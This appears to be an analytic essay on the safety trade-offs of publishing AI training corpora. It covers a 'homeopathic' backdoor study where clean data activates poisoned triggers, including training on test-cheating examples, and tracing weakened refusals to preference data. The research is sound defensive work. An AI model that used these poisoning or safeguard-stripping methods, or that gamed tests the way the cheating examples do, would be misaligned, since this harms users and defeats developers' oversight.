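People can find planted material in a corpus only if they can recognise it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes cases in which a poisoned dataset has little effect on its own but creates a backdoor once someone adds clean data of the same kind.

In one experiment, researchers told an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, none of which contained a word of German. Another copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, a new copy trained on the combined set answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

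They think this happens because the poisoned data always combines the name with the number task, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with German. The model learns to associate German with the task, which makes up most of the prompt, so the effect stays hidden in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without any German influence, so the model comes to associate German with the name instead.

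Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula. If *P* is the number of poisoned examples, *C* the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1, then the share of the behaviour that the model picks up is:

*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*/*P* + *k*/(*a* + *qC*))

Here *k* and *a* are constants. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of 1,500 and 50, the formula gives 3 per cent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76 per cent after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. The second figure is close to the measured 72 per cent, but this only weakly supports the explanation because they chose the constants for illustration. The formula also does not predict that, with enough poisoned examples, a second model learned the behaviour without any clean data.

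The effect also occurred with misconduct. Clarke and colleagues trained the Qwen model on examples of cheating on tests, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. When they later gave the model that instruction with unrelated questions, 6.7 per cent of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When they replaced four-fifths of the cheating examples in the training data with ordinary answers, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent.

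This result seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data made little difference, but they never tested planted documents without clean ones.

Auditing a published corpus on its own can therefore miss a backdoor. A team could train a test model on one dataset, find nothing wrong and publish the dataset, and another team could then activate a backdoor by mixing in its own data. Developers often combine datasets, as the reuse of Nvidia's collections shows. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal each example's source, such as distinctive templates, before mixing data from different sources, but they have not tested this.

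The evidence is still narrow because Clarke and colleagues tested only a small image classifier and two small language models, used poisoned data they had made themselves, and did not test pretraining. Developers that keep their data secret could have the same problem, since they also combine data from many sources. Either kind of developer can test the complete mixture before release, but with a fully open model, outsiders can also repeat the test on the same mixture if they later suspect a backdoor.

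## What is gained by releasing everything, and can the hazardous parts be held back?

A training corpus that exposes people's passports can also help researchers find out why a model behaves as it does. With only the weights, they can observe a behaviour and sometimes locate it inside the network, but they can't look up the training text that produced it, or remove that text and retrain the model. If developers held back the hazardous parts of a release, the loss to research would depend on which parts researchers use.

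### Tracing weakened safeguards to training examples

Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining AI models, used Ai2's releases to find the causes of a safety failure in OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the model refused certain harmful requests after supervised training. After preference tuning, it complied with many of them if the request included an instruction about format, such as a word limit. Ai2 had published a checkpoint from between the two stages, so the researchers could tell that preference tuning had introduced the failure.

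The researchers measured how the network's internal activity differed between compliant answers and refusals, then searched the preference data for pairs of answers that differed in the same way. In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was harmful or explicit, the preferred answer complied and the rejected answer refused, so tuning on these pairs rewarded the model for complying. They then changed the data and repeated the preference tuning.

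| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked of 378,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the answers of the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

Swapping the answers slightly lowered the model's math score, but the other two changes did not. Ranking the whole dataset took about 12 H100-hours, or $30 at the price Goodfire assumed. With the finished weights alone, the researchers could have found that the model complied, but not which examples caused it to do so.

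Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict such effects before training. They worked mainly with Dolci, the collection of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which summarises the work, reports that the predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in what the models learned. Some pairs rewarded the model for answering dangerous questions that the user had presented as fiction. When the team corrected for these pairs, the model's general performance improved by a similar amount without the loss of safety.

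The team also found problems that few people would think to test for. Preference tuning made models invent web links on sensitive topics and flatter users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. One group of training examples rewarded enthusiastic stories about characters whose flatulence kills fish. Even after finding the causes of the invented links and the flattery, the team could only partly correct them.

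Ai2 presents this as research on Olmo, but Goodfire writes that it mostly used Dolci to train other base models, with sizes from 8 billion (Llama 3.1 8B) to 70 billion parameters. Published data can therefore help make other developers' models safer, just as a published recipe can help someone specialise those models. Both organisations have reasons to advertise the results, since Goodfire is building the method into a product and Ai2 wants people to use its models.

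*Where do LLM values come from* supports the basic finding. It tested Olmo 3 7B at successive training stages and found that supervised training made the model safer and preference tuning then made it less safe.

Tracing works less well for other behaviours. Rosser and Lee studied seven habits that Olmo 3 7B shows after supervised training, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling people that their feelings are valid. They used several methods to find the examples most responsible for each habit, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent, and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10 per cent that seemed most responsible did not make the model say it less often.

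The exception was refusing harmful requests, which the team could reduce by removing the right examples. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned the other habits in midtraining, and that almost any further training as an assistant brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of these habits, but not refusal. To save money, they trained a small add-on to the model with 1 per cent of the original examples, so the full dataset might give different results. Both teams could trace refusals to particular data, which is encouraging for limiting misuse.

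An attacker could use the same methods to find the examples that weaken a model's safeguards. This adds little risk, because removing refusals from finished weights is already easy.

### Tracing abilities to the corpus

Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech asked which pretraining documents taught Olmo 3 to reason about people's beliefs, feelings and intentions. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how they used influence functions, which estimate how much a training document affected the answer to a test question. The corpus has about 1.26 billion documents, so they sampled 5.68 million from 576 categories.

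Social reasoning depended unusually heavily on literature, question-and-answer threads and other writing full of dialogue. Knowledge of social science, like knowledge of science, depended more on explanatory writing. When the researchers made the model unlearn the most influential documents in the literature category, its score on a test of social reasoning fell further than when it unlearned random documents from that category. This suggests that the documents mattered, but training a new model without them would give stronger evidence, because unlearning can suppress an ability without removing it.

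The method could also help developers filter hazardous subjects out of training data. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem how training text gives rise to a model's abilities, and ask whether a model could learn something dangerous from documents that each look harmless. A developer that could trace a hazardous ability to the documents behind it might remove fewer useful ones. Someone who wanted to restore the ability could use the same ranking to choose documents for fine-tuning. Matlin and Chakraborty did not test either use.

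Access to the corpus also makes test results easier to interpret. *LUMOS* (2026) compares OLMo 2's answers to 1,387 factual questions based on text in its corpus with its answers to 744 questions on facts it had not seen. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same model family because researchers can check that the test questions are not in the training data. Evaluators who measure dangerous knowledge need this check too, because a model that has memorised a public test will seem more capable than it is.

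Some experiments require researchers to repeat part of the original training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gave a small OLMo 2 model harmless quirks, such as a tendency to mention Italian food, by altering 1.2 to 2.4 per cent of its preference data. It also added the quirks to a finished model by fine-tuning, as someone with only the weights would have to do. How easily interpretability tools could detect a quirk depended strongly on how the model had acquired it. A tool that works on fine-tuned copies may therefore work less well on faults that arise in ordinary training.

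Data filtering is even harder to study from finished weights, because a proper test compares models trained with and without the filter. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a long training run. Researchers can find some mistakes earlier by removing a harmless subject from a published corpus and training small models. A university group could afford to train several versions of the smallest Olmicro model.

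### Does safety research need open data?

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of open-model safety needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. They reviewed what developers reported about ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. For six families, the developers described some curation of data for safety, but five of those descriptions ran to a paragraph or less. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone retrains the model to cause harm, and no developer mentioned training a model to resist such tampering. Developers may have done more than they reported, but other researchers can't learn from that work unless it is published.

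A developer could answer much of this criticism without publishing its corpus by reporting how many documents it removed, how accurate the filter was, how much the filtering cost and how the model behaved after fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues do not ask all developers to publish their training data. They also think it is unclear whether having to obtain data is a real obstacle to attackers. If it isn't, withholding data would hinder research without giving much protection.

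The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) rates data curation and full-access audits as two of the most important precautions. An auditor with the weights can fine-tune the model and measure how dangerous it becomes. But the auditor would also need the data to find out why a filter failed and whether the same mistake is likely in the next model.

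Many of these benefits might survive if developers gave data only to vetted researchers. Goodfire and a university laboratory would probably qualify. But Matlin argues that independent researchers could not do this kind of work if they depended entirely on private companies for access. An application process might also discourage projects like Rosser and Lee's. They did theirs largely during the exploratory phase of a training programme, and it produced a mostly negative result that a developer would have little reason to commission.

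Vetting also gives the developer influence over who examines its model. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers do not consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and put legal or technical obstacles in their way. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, but someone would have to pay for that body and for the researchers' computers. Other researchers would need access to the same data to check the results.

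However, none of these projects on Olmo needed a collection of dangerous biology papers. Goodfire's project and Rosser and Lee's needed post-training examples, and the Georgia Tech team's needed ordinary text. A developer could publish both and restrict only the hazardous documents. Vetted access would then cover a small amount of research, mainly on whether the filter for hazardous documents worked, so delays in vetting would do less damage.

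### Ways to hold back part of a release

A developer that wants to publish most of a pipeline can withhold some documents, limit who receives them or publish them later. It can also describe the data instead of releasing it, or keep the filter secret.

| Restriction | What outside researchers lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything except flagged documents | The ability to check the filter's mistakes | The documents may be in a public source |
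| Describe the corpus without releasing it | The ability to search it, trace behaviour or retrain | Outsiders can't verify the description |
| Require registration or approval | Time, and access for people who don't qualify | One recipient can leak a copy |
| Delay the release | Early research and corrections | Some material stays just as hazardous |
| Keep the filter secret | The ability to test or reuse it | Comparing corpora may reveal what it removed |

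Withholding flagged documents restricts outside research the least if the developer removed them before training. Outsiders can still repeat the training run exactly, because the model wasn't trained on them. But they can't find out how many harmless documents the filter removed, or train an unfiltered model for comparison. If the model was trained on the flagged documents, outsiders can't repeat the run.

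Withholding hazardous documents protects little if they are also in a public source, as they were for Deep Ignorance. A text developer could follow LAION's example and remove harmless material too, so that comparing the released dataset with the public source would reveal less. However, the developer would lose useful training data, and an attacker could probably still find the hazardous documents among those removed.

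Describing the training data takes little effort and exposes no documents. A description can cover sources, dates, languages and the proportion of text on each subject. That is enough to answer some questions about bias or copyright, but not to trace a model's fault to a particular training example. Outsiders also have to trust that the description is accurate. Casper and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that would let a developer show it had excluded certain data without publishing the corpus, but these proofs currently take far too much computing for models with billions of parameters and trillions of tokens.

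WMDP published its test questions openly but put its collection of biology papers behind a registration form. The papers are ordinary published research, so the form mainly restricts access to the experts' selection of them. It creates a record of who asked for the collection and may deter casual misuse. Unless someone checks identities, it won't stop a person who gives a false name.

Stricter checks help more, but they become less reliable as more people pass them. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking the data, the chance of at least one leak is

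1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each recipient has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the data, the chance of at least one leak is 5 per cent with 50 recipients and 63 per cent with 1,000. These figures are illustrative, but they are a reason to restrict a small, hazardous collection that few people need rather than a whole corpus that thousands want. A secure research environment, like the one in the Biosecurity Data Levels proposal, lowers each recipient's chance of leaking the data because recipients never take a copy away.

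Ai2 once restricted a whole corpus, releasing the first version of Dolma in August 2023 under a licence called ImpACT. The licence's conditions depended on how risky Ai2 judged the material to be, and Ai2 rated Dolma as medium risk. Users had to give their contact details and intended use, disclose anything they derived from the corpus, and pass on the same restrictions. The licence also prohibited uses such as disinformation and military surveillance.

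In April 2024, Ai2 switched Dolma to ODC-BY, a standard data licence that mainly requires users to credit the source. It most likely did so because the old conditions hindered the research Dolma was meant to support, not because it had found the text to be safer than it thought. Under the old licence, anyone who combined Dolma with other data had to apply Ai2's restrictions to the result, while similar corpora came with fewer conditions. Ai2 already distributed C4, an older web corpus, under ODC-BY. The change probably added little risk, because much of Dolma came from public web archives and criminals would have ignored the old restrictions anyway.

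Delaying release reduces the risk from some material more than from other material. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) describes how Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then widened access, and published the weights last. Defenders can use the time before the weights are out to repair software. Delaying publication of a corpus gives services time to revoke leaked passwords and the developer time to remove private documents. But a face is just as recognisable after a delay, and instructions for making a pathogen are just as dangerous.

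Keeping only the filter secret doesn't help if outsiders can compare the source corpus with the filtered one. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the filter and other developers from using it. A developer could share the filter privately with other developers, who could then remove the same material without telling the public where to find it.

Tse and colleagues mention an early method for withholding an ability instead of documents. The developer trains the model so that selected abilities are in separate modules, then leaves those modules out of the release. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. It would also have the same problem as filtering, because outsiders could try to train a replacement for a missing module if the developer published the documents used to train it.

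### How laws and definitions treat data and recipes

US policy has mostly concerned weights. In July 2024, the NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict the weights on the evidence then available. President Biden had used an executive order to request a report specifically on models with widely available weights, so the release of data and code was not its central question. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

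Export controls also have limited reach over published material. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The article opens with a case involving closed models, in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. No developer could withdraw weights or a corpus that people had already downloaded.

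US export regulations have generally exempted technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. The exemption covers published training code and technical data as well as weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones, and the government abandoned it that May. However, the government set a precedent for treating a published recipe as dangerous in 2020, when it extended the regulations to files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a firearm.

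The exemption could even discourage a developer from restricting access, because data that people can get only after approval may not count as published. This could matter for technical data on weapons or pathogens, where restricted access would be most useful, but it makes little difference for ordinary web text, which rarely needs an export licence.

The European Union's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing the technical documentation that other providers must keep for regulators and supply to companies that build on their models. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use under a free and open-source licence. They don't have to publish the training corpus, so a weights-only release can get the same exemption as a full one.

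The relief does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B took about a tenth of that by the usual formula. Publishing a corpus does not move a model into this category, but regulators can consider the size and quality of the training data when they assess a model below the threshold.

All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. Lawmakers kept this duty for open-source models because releasing weights may reveal little about the data. The European Commission's template asks for the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, not for individual documents. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. It gives an attacker little help, but it also isn't detailed enough for a researcher to trace a model's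 behaviour to its training data.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must say where to get any publicly available data, but they may describe data they can't legally share instead of releasing it.

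This definition lets a developer withhold some data but requires it to release the code for processing and filtering data. A developer that follows the definition and trains on public web text therefore gives outsiders most of what they need to identify the documents it removed. The definition has no exception for filters that would lead people to hazardous text.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework rewards publishing data more directly, because its highest class requires the training datasets as well as the weights and code. The openness index from Artificial Analysis also gives developers a higher score for publishing more data. A developer that withholds a small hazardous subset might therefore get a lower score or miss the highest class, even if the rest of its release is more useful than most releases.

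None of these AI rules and definitions addresses the risk that publishing a corpus or recipe could help someone build a harmful model. Other laws limit what developers can publish, but they protect privacy and copyright or prohibit abuse images. Bloomfield and colleagues' data controls for pathogens would address misuse directly, but they are still a proposal.

### What the new risk frameworks leave out

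Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai, so one of the two organisations behind it has a commercial interest in open weights. They recognise that the benefits of openness depend on whether a developer also shares its data, code and documentation, and that nobody can reproduce a model's training from the weights alone. But when they discuss risk, they consider only what people can do with the weights.

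The omission matters most in Tse and colleagues' advice on filtering. They call data filtering one of the most durable defences because, they say, downstream users can't reactivate an ability the model never learned. But experiments on filtered models show that users can teach the model that ability, sometimes for less than $100 if they have suitable data. Tse and colleagues warn that a filtered model can use hazardous information from its prompt or a search tool, but they don't mention that the developer might publish the documents it filtered out.

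Their method could cover the release of training data with little change. They already ask developers to repeat their tests when the training data or the form of release changes. A developer could treat publishing a corpus as such a change and measure how far someone with the corpus could retrain the model. It could then apply the framework's release options, such as staged release or access for vetted researchers, to the data as well as the weights. The Inkling assessment, like other published tests of this kind, covered only the weights.

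AI researchers and officials met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. Their statement, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes data filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open model. It recommends that developers share filters for material such as bioweapon protocols, because filters are easy to share and no developer benefits from having such material in its training data. It does not discuss whether to make those filters public. Attackers could run a public filter on a public corpus to collect the documents it was designed to exclude.
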